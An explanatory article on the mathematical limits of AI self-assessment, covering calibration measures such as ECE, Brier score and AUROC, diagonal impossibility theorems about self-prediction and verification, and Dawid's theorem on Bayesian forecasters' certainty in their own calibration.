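# Formal limits on how well an AI system can judge its own reliability

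## What it means for a system to judge its own reliability

Formal limits on self-assessment are mathematical results about how accurately an AI system can judge whether its own output is right. The subject has become practical with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When asked, a language model will give a number for its confidence in an answer or a verdict on its own proof, and at the end of a programming job it will usually report that the job is done. These outputs are self-reports. A self-assessment is the judgement that a system forms in its computation about whether its output is correct, even if it never states that judgement. A self-report may not match the self-assessment.

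*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. One attaches low confidence to its wrong answers, so a user can catch them, while the other's errors look exactly like its correct answers. Software agents, which chain several model calls, also depend on confidence to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop. Developers seldom publish calibration results, though. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports and model cards of nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but they grant that they may have missed isolated cases.

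### Four questions that look like one

A system that assesses its own reliability faces four questions. The first is whether a particular answer is right, which matters to a person who has that answer in hand. The second is how often the system is right on a given kind of question, which matters to a person deciding whether to adopt it for such questions. If that person plans to use the system's confidence figures, say by sending every answer below 80% to a human checker, they also need an answer to the third question, which is how far off those figures are. The fourth is whether the system can show that it is reliable, since an auditor will want evidence that could convince someone who does not already trust it.

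Different theorems limit different kinds of self-judgment. Self-reference proofs construct questions that a system fails to answer correctly. For example, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) shows that an accurate and trusted system must sometimes decline to answer. The self-evaluation theorem in *The Verification Tax* (2026) shows that, without true outcomes to check against, any estimate of the error in a system's confidence figures fails in some possible world. Other bounds determine how many checked answers an auditor needs. All of these results would apply even to a system that correctly answered every question anyone ever put to it.

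### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability that a system attaches to its answer being correct. For language models there is more than one place to read it. A model writes text in small units called tokens and assigns each a probability given what came before, so the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product

$$p(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

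Researchers often take the $T$-th root of the probability of a $T$-token answer, since long answers otherwise get low probabilities just for being long. The model can also state its confidence as a number in its answer, or show doubt by hedging or refusing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model can have good token probabilities and poor stated confidence, or the reverse, and users normally see only the text.

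Checking any of them requires a label for each answer, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 40 of those are correct. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 30 of those are correct.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. With $C$ for the confidence and $Z$ for the label, a system is perfectly calibrated if $\Pr(Z=1 \mid C)=C$, so that of all the answers with confidence 0.9, nine in ten are correct. This is a property of a population of answers, and no single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

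$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

In the example, the 0.9 bin has a gap of 0.1 because only 80% of its answers are correct, and the 0.6 bin has no gap. The ECE is $0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0=0.05$.

Now take a second system, also right on 70 of the 100, which states 0.7 confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to pick out the 30 wrong answers.

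What it lacks is discrimination. The common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. Ties count half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out, so

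$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(C^{+}>C^{-})+\tfrac12\Pr(C^{+}=C^{-}),$$

where $C^{+}$ is the confidence of the correct answer and $C^{-}$ that of the incorrect one. A system that always states the same figure scores exactly 0.5, which is chance. The two-level system has $70\times 30=2{,}100$ such pairs. It wins 800 of them outright and ties on 1,000, for an AUROC of about 0.62. That is better than chance, though hardly impressive.

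The difference matters when a system can abstain. If the two-level system declines every question on which its confidence is 0.6, it answers half the questions and gets 80% of those right. The constant system has the same confidence on every question, so it can only answer all of them or none.

### The Brier score, and why honesty pays under some measures only

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence $c_i$ and label $z_i$:

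$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. For the two-level system, the sum over the 100 answers is $40(0.1)^2+10(0.9)^2+30(0.4)^2+20(0.6)^2=20.5$, so its score is 0.205. The constant system scores $0.7(0.3)^2+0.3(0.7)^2=0.21$. The Brier score therefore ranks the two-level system first, while ECE ranks it second.

*Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the formula that explains why. If the system uses $K$ distinct confidence values $q_k$, each on $n_k$ answers of which a fraction $\bar q_k$ are correct, then

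$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k(q_k-\bar q_k)^2+\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\,\bar q_k(1-\bar q_k).$$

The left-hand sum is the calibration loss. The right-hand sum is the refinement loss, which shrinks as the system sorts its answers into groups that are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. The two-level system has a calibration loss of 0.005 and a refinement loss of 0.200, compared with 0 and 0.210 for the constant system. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 would remove the calibration loss without changing the ranking of answers.

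| | States 0.9 or 0.6 | Same system, 0.9 corrected to 0.8 | States 0.7 every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

A Brier score is hard to interpret on its own, because a low score may mean only that the questions were easy. *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out that always stating the overall success rate $q$ gives a score of $q(1-q)$, which is 0.21 at 70% accuracy but 0.09 at 90%.

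The Brier score's main attraction is that it is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term for scores that act as rewards. Write $S(P,Q)$ for the expected reward of a forecaster who reports $P$ while believing $Q$. The rule is proper if $S(Q,Q)\ge S(P,Q)$ for all $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if equality holds only when $P=Q$. The Brier score is a penalty, so the inequality flips, and the check takes one line. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the system states $c$, its expected penalty is

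$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $c=p$ and nowhere else.

Honest reporting does not always minimise ECE. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider $T$ cases whose true probabilities are spread uniformly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports each probability exactly has no calibration error over the whole population. In a finite sample, though, nearly every report is a different number, so each is in a group of one with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, and the measured error is at least 1/3. A forecaster who ignores the cases and always says 0.5 gets an error of order $\sqrt{1/T}$, which is close to zero for a large sample. Wider bins reduce this problem but do not remove it. They also prove that, for all previously known calibration measures, replacing a set of predictions with its average never raises the measured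 error. They then construct a measure that honest reporting does minimise. Until a measure like this is in common use, a low ECE is weak evidence that a system reports what its computations support.

This gap does occur in language models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's success rate dropped by 39.1% from an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, while its mean confidence dropped by 9.7%. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three ways of reading confidence had statistically indistinguishable ECEs of between 0.036 and 0.043, though the pooled figures come from somewhat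 different sets of questions for each signal. One of the three, a behavioural consensus measure, had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that credits a signal for separating answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely.

A system's confidence also implies an estimate of its own score. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) note in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that a stated probability of $p$ implies an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$. For the two-level system, this averages 0.165, below the actual 0.205, because the system is overconfident at its higher confidence level. But a predictor that states 1/2 on every yes-or-no question has a squared error of exactly 1/4 regardless of the outcome. It forecasts its own loss perfectly, even though its probabilities may be far from the true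 frequencies.

### How to read an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem shows that nobody can solve a particular problem as the theorem states it. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of these results and finds that some are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. Most misreadings come from dropping a quantifier, such as "for all" or "there exists". "Every system errs on some question" is much weaker than "there is some question on which every system errs", and neither gives the share of questions a system gets wrong.

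The dispute over hallucination, the production of false content by language models, shows how much this matters. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses a diagonal argument, a proof that constructs the problem case from the systems themselves, to show that all computable language models hallucinate. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, strengthen the theorem by proving that there is a single assignment of acceptable answers to inputs under which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. They also prove a result that seems to contradict this. For any set of acceptable answers and any distribution of inputs, some training procedure makes the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, given enough correct training examples from that distribution.

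Both are true, because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. Suppose we draw a positive whole number at random, getting 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, halving each time. The chance of drawing a number above 20 is less than one in a million, even though there are infinitely many such numbers.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault, not the diagonal argument. This follows from their theorem, but the theorem can require a very large amount of data. The procedure in their proof memorises its training examples and returns a blank for anything else, and the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. Their theorem is therefore about as far removed from what a developer can achieve as the theorem that hallucination is inevitable. But it does show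 that "inevitable" referred to the existence of errors, not their frequency.

Computer scientists faced the same issue when judging the speed of algorithms. The simplex method, a 1940s procedure for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, routinely handles problems with millions of variables, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, calls this perhaps the most famous failure of worst-case analysis, which summarises an algorithm by its performance on the least favourable input. Average-case analysis instead measures typical performance over a fixed probability distribution of inputs. While a guarantee that holds in the worst case is very strong, an impossibility that holds only in the worst case is weak because one contrived case is enough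 to prove it. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) accordingly adds the words "in the worst case" when it restates the result on calibration without labels. Roughgarden makes an exception for security, which also matters for self-reports. If an attacker is searching for inputs on which a system is confidently wrong, it makes sense to plan for the worst case.

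Limits on self-assessment also differ in whether more data would remove them. Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility theorems into five categories by mechanism, and three of them bear on this question (the other two are trade-offs between goals and computational cost). Limits on deduction, such as Gödel's and Turing's, concern what a formal system can prove or a program can decide, so more data does not remove them. Under indistinguishability, two different realities produce identical observations, and even infinitely many observations of the same kind cannot show which one is true. Only a new kind of observation or an extra assumption can do that. Limits on induction come from having seen too little so far. A bound on how many labels an audit needs is a limit of this kind, and an auditor can meet it by collecting enough labels.

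Proof, experiment and observation of systems in use support different sorts of claim. A theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet, but whether a given product meets them is an empirical question. Controlled experiments measure particular models on questions with known answers. They are the best way to find out why a model's confidence is inaccurate, because they can vary one thing at a time, but their results may not hold for another model or another wording of the prompt. Observation in deployment captures the questions people really ask and the consequences of wrong answers, though the true outcomes are often missing and several causes usually change at once. No run of successes can prove that a system never fails in some way, but a single recorded failure can disprove it. An experiment cannot overturn a valid theorem, but it can show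 that an assumption fails for the systems being studied or that the bad case hardly ever comes up.

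## Proofs that use self-reference

A program can have a complete description of itself, so self-reference is not the obstacle to self-assessment, although several of the limits come from programs that refer to themselves. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved what is now called the recursion theorem. For every computable function $f(s,x)$ there is a program with source code $e$ whose output on every input $x$ is $f(e,x)$. A programmer can therefore write any program as if its first line were "let $s$ be my own source code".

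A program can contain a complete description of itself without an endless series of descriptions of descriptions, because it can use one piece of text twice. Suppose a program has two parts. Part 1 is an instruction to store the text of part 2. Part 2 is a routine that, for a stored text $t$, prints an instruction to store $t$ and then prints $t$ itself. When the program runs, $t$ is the text of part 2, so the program prints part 1 followed by part 2, which is the whole program. A longer program can do the same and compute with the result instead of printing it. No logical principle prevents an AI system from having its own code and exact parameters available to it.

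### From self-description to self-prediction

A complete description of a program is not always enough to work out what the program will do. Alan Turing showed this in the 1930s with the halting problem, which asks whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose a program $H$ could take any source code and always return the correct verdict. Then a programmer could write the following program, $D$:

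```
s = my own source code
if H(s) == "halts":  loop forever
else:                stop
```

If $H$ returns "halts", $D$ runs forever. If $H$ returns "does not halt", $D$ stops. $H$ is wrong either way, so no such $H$ exists.

The prediction fails because $D$ runs it and then does the opposite, even though both programs have all of $D$'s code. The same thing happens when a system predicts itself. If a program must announce whether its next output will be "yes" or "no", and its code then prints the other word, the announcement is always false.

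In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Answering every arithmetic question correctly is such a property, so no program can take arbitrary source code and always decide whether it has that property. Rice's and Turing's theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they allow correct verdicts on particular programs, and engineers routinely prove that particular programs halt.

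### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

$H$ had to give a verdict every time. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California let the system abstain, and they define three properties that it might have:

- A system is accurate if it never answers wrongly. If it is randomised, every answer that it gives with non-zero probability must be correct.
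- A group of people trusts a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The grounds can be a proof, a track record or anything else, and the assumption may be mistaken.
- A system reasons at human level if it can solve, with non-zero probability, every instance of a task for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their main theorem is that no system has all three.

In the proof, the system $A$ has to decide whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it halts on every input. In the simplest version, $A$ is deterministic and always halts. The "Gödel program" runs $A$ on the Gödel program's own code. If $A$ answers "well-behaved", the program loops forever, so the answer is wrong. Otherwise, the program returns 0. An accurate $A$ therefore never answers "well-behaved" for this program, which means that the program returns 0 and is well-behaved. Anyone who assumes that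 $A$ is accurate can prove the correct answer this way, but $A$ cannot give it.

A second version drops the assumptions that $A$ is deterministic and always halts. The Gödel program takes as input a program $P$ and a step-by-step record of $A$ evaluating $P$. If the record is valid and ends with the verdict "well-behaved", the Gödel program runs $P$ on that same input and puts "Not" in front of the output. If $A$ is accurate, $P$ halts, so the Gödel program does too. But if a valid record showed $A$ calling the Gödel program itself well-behaved, the program's output on that record would have to equal the same output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. No such record can exist, so even a randomised $A$ has zero probability of calling the Gödel program well-behaved.

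A human who trusts $A$ can take its accuracy as a premise and conclude that the program halts. Without that premise, the human can prove only that the program halts if $A$ is accurate, which $A$ could also prove. To drop that condition, $A$ would have to assume its own accuracy, and Löb's theorem limits how far a formal system can prove its own soundness.

So the human's advantage comes from being outside the system, and a second AI system that took $A$'s accuracy as a premise would have the same advantage. People have similar blind spots. For example, nobody can truthfully answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?" Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior. They also distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that Gödel's theorem shows human minds surpass any machine. A central objection to that argument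 is that humans cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

A developer could train a new version, $A'$, to handle $A$'s Gödel program, but $A'$ would have a Gödel program of its own.

### What remains when there is a deadline

Real systems run under time limits, and a time limit removes the undecidability, because one can find out whether a program halts within $T$ steps by running it for $T$ steps. Panigrahy and Sharan show that a limit remains, but it concerns the amount of computation required.

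The argument uses a program that runs $A$ to determine whether the program itself will halt within $T$ steps. If $A$ outputs that it will not, the program stops at once. Otherwise it loops forever. If $A$ is accurate, the program cannot halt within $T$ steps, and the proof of this is short however large $T$ is. But if $A$ output this correct answer before step $T-c$, where $c$ is the small fixed number of steps taken by the surrounding instructions, the program would halt in time and $A$ would be wrong. $A$ therefore has to abstain or compute for almost $T$ steps.

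Suppose $T$ steps take a year and users will wait a minute. $A$ cannot settle the question in that minute, though it could answer correctly if it had the full year. A person who trusts $A$ can settle it in a few lines of reasoning.

### A theorem about calibration, in an unusual sense

Requiring only calibration instead of perfect accuracy does not remove the limit, according to Theorem 5.2 (Theorem 24 in the version published at the FORC conference in 2026). A system is calibrated in the paper's sense if, whenever it outputs "halts" with some probability $p>0$ on a program, that program halts with a probability between $p-0.25$ and $p+0.25$. The same condition applies to "does not halt". The theorem states that for every calibrated system that always terminates, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

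The $p$ in this definition is the share of runs on which a randomised system gives a verdict, not a confidence that the system states. Suppose a system outputs "halts" on 70% of its runs on some program and abstains on the rest. The definition then requires the program to halt with probability between 0.45 and 0.95. A program with no randomness halts with probability 0 or 1, so the system does not meet the definition. If it instead output "halts, 70% confident" on every run, $p$ would be 1 and the stated 70% would have no effect.

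The definition also applies to each program separately, not to a population of answers. A system could have an expected calibration error of zero over all submitted programs and still fail to meet the definition on one of them. So the theorem doesn't limit calibration as forecasters and machine-learning researchers usually measure it.

The proof uses a program that runs $A$ on the program's own code many times and compares how often $A$ outputs "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads. The program loops forever if "halts" is more frequent and halts if heads is more frequent. When the two rates differ, the comparison misidentifies the higher one with probability at most 0.01.

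| Probability $p$ that $A$ outputs "halts" | Probability that the program halts | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | More than 0.49 |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1 | At least 0.4 |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | At least 0.99 | More than 0.49 |
| 0 | At least 0.99 | Condition does not apply |

Every value of $p$ except 0 breaks the tolerance of 0.25. A calibrated $A$ therefore never outputs "halts", so the program halts with probability at least 0.99.

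The proof shows that $A$ never gives the correct verdict. This is enough to conclude that the system misses an answer that a person can prove by assuming the system is calibrated. The proof doesn't show that $A$ always abstains, however. The program fails to halt with probability at most 0.01, so $A$ could still satisfy the definition while outputting "does not halt" on up to about a quarter of its runs.

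### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

The hard questions so far have been about programs, but *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar result for questions that look like school arithmetic. In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, each with its own delivery rate, and the task is to choose how long each treatment lasts so that the total time is as short as possible. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the shortest option is the second treatment alone, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any split between the treatments takes the same time.

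The difficulty comes from how the question describes the rates. Turing allowed a number to be described by a program that prints closer and closer approximations to it, so 0.999… and 1.000… both describe the number 1. Many different sentences can then pose the same problem. An AI reasons consistently, in the paper's sense, if it always gives an output and, whenever it answers one sentence correctly, also answers every equivalent sentence correctly. The paradox has five parts.

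**Part I.** If each problem can appear in only one wording, some AI gets every problem right. In the sets of problems that the theorem uses, exactly one problem has more than one solution. The AI can store an answer to the single wording of that problem. For any other problem, it can read digits until it can tell the rates apart.

**Part II.** If the AI has to answer every equivalent sentence, it will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited memory and time. A simplified version of the dosage problem shows why. The first rate is fixed at 1/2, and the program that describes the second rate contains the AI's own code. This program prints 0.5 over and over while it runs the AI on the question in which the program appears (the recursion theorem makes this possible). Once the AI has answered, the program changes the digits it has yet to print. If the AI gave the first treatment at least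 half the time, the program makes the second rate slightly above 1/2, so the right plan uses only the second treatment. If the AI favoured the second treatment, the program makes the rate slightly below 1/2, so the right plan uses only the first. The AI can avoid a wrong answer only by never answering, in which case the rates are equal and any split would have been correct.

**Part III.** Checking the AI's answer is harder than solving the problem, although it is usually easier to check a solution than to find one. The reason is that a problem may have several correct solutions, and knowing one does not show whether a different answer is also correct. Suppose a checker knows that "second treatment only" is correct, and the AI has answered "first treatment only". The AI is right if the two rates are exactly equal, but no finite number of matching digits can establish that. Bastounis and colleagues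 prove that every checker that always gives a verdict is wrong infinitely often, even when it is given a correct solution.

Randomness does not help, because no randomised checker is right with probability above one half on every input. Flipping a coin already achieves one half. This limit applies only to guarantees that cover all inputs, so the theorem allows a checker that is right 99.9% of the time on every question anyone asks but no better than a coin on an infinite set of contrived ones.

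The proof turns randomised checkers into deterministic ones. Suppose a checker is right with probability above 1/2 on every input in some set. A deterministic program can then go through longer and longer sequences of coin flips and add up the probability of each verdict. When the total for one verdict passes 1/2, that verdict must be correct. Bastounis and colleagues conclude from this that an AI cannot be "almost sure", and that it either knows with certainty or is at 50/50. This goes too far as a description of confidence, because their probability comes from the checker's coin flips on one fixed input, whereas 95% confidence is a claim about how often answers like this one are correct. The deterministic program may also need exponentially more time than the checker it replaces.

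**Part IV.** An AI can be correct without any possible proof that it is. For a suitable family of sentences with one wording per problem, some AI answers all of them correctly, but for one sentence the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute that its answer is correct. (The proof assumes that these axioms prove no false statement of a certain simple kind.)

**Part V.** An AI that may answer "I don't know" can be consistent and never wrong. It is given a time limit with each question, and within that limit it either returns a correct answer with a proof or abstains. In the dosage problem, it reads digits until the rates differ and abstains if they still match when time runs out. With a long enough limit, the AI answers any problem that has a single solution, but it abstains on the problem with several solutions however long it runs.

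Bastounis and colleagues define the "I don't know" function of such an AI as the function that separates the sentences it eventually answers from those it never answers. For this collection of problems, no program can compute that function in advance. "I don't know" therefore means only that the AI has not found the answer within the time limit, and more time may or may not help. This self-report is always true, but it is less informative than a confidence level.

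### Inference devices and the limits of storage

These proofs all assume that the AI is a computer program, but the physicist David Wolpert found a version that doesn't need this assumption. His inference device is any physical thing that someone can set up to answer a yes-or-no question about the universe it is part of. In a possible history $u$ of the universe, $X(u)$ is the device's set-up, including the question put to it, and $Y(u)$ is its conclusion, either $+1$ or $-1$. The device can infer a yes-or-no fact $\Gamma(u)$ if one set-up gives $Y(u)=\Gamma(u)$ in every history with that set-up, and another gives $Y(u)=-\Gamma(u)$ in every history with that other set-up.

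Let $\Gamma$ be the opposite of the device's conclusion, so $\Gamma(u)=-Y(u)$. The first set-up would then require $Y(u)=-Y(u)$, which is impossible because $Y(u)$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. So every device fails on some fact, regardless of the laws of physics or its computing power.

A second theorem shows that two devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions if any set-up of one can occur alongside any set-up of the other. If the first device is set up to match the second's conclusion and the second is set up to contradict the first's, no pair of conclusions satisfies both. Two AI systems therefore cannot both be perfect judges of each other. Brcic and Yampolskiy report that Wolpert's framework also implies limits on memory, observation and control, and that later work extended it to show that nothing inside the universe can model the universe completely.

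A different argument, based on storage, is that a memory of $n$ bits cannot hold both a body of knowledge and a complete account of where that knowledge fails. This is easy to prove for yes-or-no questions. Suppose that a system has stored answers to $N$ questions and a list marking each answer right or wrong. Flipping the answers marked wrong would give the correct answers to all $N$ questions, so a complete account of the errors is enough to remove them. There are $2^N$ possible combinations of correct answers, but $n$ bits can be in only $2^n$ states. If $n$ is smaller than $N$, then for some combinations no state of the memory can hold both the system's answers and an accurate list of which are wrong.

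Hardly anyone needs a complete account, though. The number of wrong answers among $N$ is a whole number from 0 to $N$, which takes about $\log_2(N+1)$ bits. For a million questions that is 20 bits, and an error rate rounded to the nearest per cent takes 7. Separate rates for a thousand topics, at that precision, would fit into less than a kilobyte. Finding out what the rates are is the hard part, and memory does not help.

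Brcic and Yampolskiy make the broader claim that no agent can be perfectly self-aware. They trace most impossibility theorems about AI to what they call capacity disparity, a mismatch in size between two related domains, such as a finite experience and the unlimited set of theories that would fit it. They list only a proof sketch in support of the self-awareness result, so it is less well established than the theorems above. Even a full proof would rule out only perfect self-awareness, and a system without it can still report its average error rate correctly.

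### What follows for ordinary questions

All these results, except Part IV of the paradox and the counting argument about storage, use a hard case constructed from the system that has to solve it. Questions about a tumour or a tax return are not constructed this way, so the theorems don't rule out a system that answers every such question correctly and correctly assesses each answer. Panigrahy and Sharan note that a system subject to their theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting instances.

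The theorems refute any developer's claim that a system answers every question and never errs, if the system accepts questions about programs. No test is needed to show that the claim is false. To avoid errors, the system has to be able to abstain. The results also count against any plan in which an AI system certifies arbitrary code, including its own, without ever abstaining or making a mistake.

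Bastounis and colleagues show that their failure sentences need be only slightly longer than the AI's own program, with at most 3,300 extra characters if the program is written in MATLAB. For a language model with 100 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, that is about 200 gigabytes of text, far more than any current product accepts as a question. They reply that only the part of the code that handles arithmetic is needed, and that this part will typically be tiny. This probably does not help with a language model, where the same parameters handle arithmetic and much else. Panigrahy and Sharan's construction is more practical because a program can call the system over the internet instead of containing it. Anyone could write a ten-line script that sends its own text to a chatbot with the question of whether the script will stop, then does the opposite of what the chatbot predicts.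 The chatbot can reply that the outcome depends on its answer, which counts as abstaining.

Bastounis and colleagues also show ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude solving one dosage-type problem, getting another wrong, and failing to check a proposed answer. These examples illustrate the paradox but do not test it. The researchers had no access to the models' code, so they could not have built the failure sentences the theorem describes, and the errors must have a more ordinary cause. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) uses the paradox to argue that benchmarks should reward abstention, but concedes that current language models do not strictly belong to the theorem's formal class. He adds that the usual practical methods, such as declining to answer when confidence falls below a threshold, are not the theorem's "I don't know" function.

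Self-reference can also arise in everyday use, without an adversary, when a self-report changes the outcome it describes. Suppose a system must state how likely its final answer is to be correct, and a company sends every answer with a stated confidence below 80% to a human reviewer. On a certain kind of question, the system is right 70% of the time, and review raises this to 95%. If the system states any figure below 80%, the answer is reviewed and the true figure is 95%. If it states 80% or more, the answer skips review and the true figure is 70%, so no stated figure is accurate. The problem disappears if the company asks instead how likely the answer is to be correct before any review, because the reply no longer affects the outcome. The impossibility proofs also depend on a reaction that jumps, as it does here at 80%. If the chance of success $f(c)$ instead changes continuously with the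 stated confidence $c$, there is always some $c$ with $f(c)=c$, and a system that states it is accurate.

The theorems also give no reason to expect models to judge themselves well on ordinary questions. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, none of which contained the model's own code. The models' stated confidence correlated at only 0.04 with their actual accuracy. After Yax and colleagues trained the models to predict their accuracy and read the predictions from the models' internal activations, the correlation on held-out topics was 0.73. Because training removed so much of the failure, a diagonal argument cannot explain it. Even after training, confidence was still far too high on many questions where a model reliably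 chose the same wrong option.

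## Whether a reasoner can believe in its own calibration

A system that assigns probabilities to events also assigns one to its own calibration, because "my 30% forecasts will come true 30% of the time" is itself an event. For one class of Bayesian forecasters, that probability is always one. A. P. Dawid proved this in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), and he thought it counted against the theory of rational belief that implies it.

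### Dawid's theorem

The theorem applies to a coherent Bayesian forecaster, which starts with a probability distribution $\Pi$ over every possible course of events and learns only by conditioning $\Pi$ on what it observes. Suppose that each evening the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the following day, and that it always learns that day's weather before making the next forecast.

A tester picks a set of days on which to compare the forecasts with the weather. The set could be all days with a forecast near 30%, or all days that follow a wet one. The only rule is that the tester must decide whether to include a day before seeing its weather. Let $c_j$ be the forecast for the $j$-th test day, and let $z_j$ be 1 if it rains on that day and 0 if it does not. If the test set never runs out, then

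$$\Pi\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(z_j-c_j)\to 0 \ \text{ as } n\to\infty\Bigr)=1.$$

In words, the forecaster is certain that its average forecast and the actual frequency of rain will converge on the test days.

The proof treats each gap $z_j-c_j$ as a bet, which is fair under $\Pi$ because $c_j$ is the forecaster's own probability of rain given all its information. Dawid divides the $j$-th gap by $j$ and adds up the results. Each gap has variance at most 1/4, so the variance of the total never exceeds $\frac14(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots)=\pi^2/24$, or about 0.41. A running total of fair bets with bounded variance converges to a finite value with probability one. A standard lemma then implies that the plain average of the gaps goes to zero.

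The simplest case is a forecaster that treats every day as an independent draw with a 90% chance of rain. It states 90% every evening, and by the law of large numbers it is certain that rain will fall on 90% of days in the long run. In a desert where it rains on 3% of days, this forecaster still states 90% and is just as certain.

The desert forecaster's belief in its own calibration is therefore no evidence that it is calibrated, because every coherent forecaster that gets this feedback holds the same belief, whether its forecasts are good or bad. Kim (2024), in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, calls a machine's forecasts "self-assured" to be well calibrated if the machine's own distribution $\Pi$ assigns probability one to their being calibrated, and "truly guaranteed" to be so if the true distribution $P$ does. Dawid's theorem provides only self-assurance.

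A guarantee that a forecaster is actually calibrated needs an assumption about the world. Suppose a forecaster believes each day has the same unknown chance of rain, and initially considers every value of that chance equally likely. After $r$ wet days out of $n$, its forecast for the next day is $(r+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the days really are independent with a constant chance of rain, the forecasts approach that chance, and the forecaster is calibrated.

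Suppose that it rains on half of all days, but on 80% of days after rain. The forecasts still approach 0.5, and a tester who looks at all days finds them well calibrated. A tester who looks only at days after rain finds an average forecast of 0.5 and a rain frequency of 0.8. Before the first forecast, the forecaster gave this mismatch probability zero.

### Certainty in the face of a bad record

People do not treat their own probabilities as infallible, and Dawid saw this as a problem for coherence. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature that it thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Over 100 days, the maximum exceeds the named figure 80 times. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. An onlooker would conclude that the forecaster guesses too low and adjust the next figure upwards.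 The forecaster has the same record, but its next figure already takes that record into account, so it cannot also think that the figure is too low. Adjusting it would mean assigning two probabilities to the same event on the same information. Dawid concluded that a sequential forecaster who recalibrates is incoherent.

Dawid also appealed to Cromwell's rule, the principle that nobody should give probability zero to something that might happen. Long-run miscalibration might happen, yet a coherent forecaster must give it probability zero. He kept the rule and said that his confidence in coherence as a universal standard was shaken. He recommended that forecasters treat their own distribution as tentatively as a piece of statistical software and replace it when it fails, though he admitted that the replacement might not do better.

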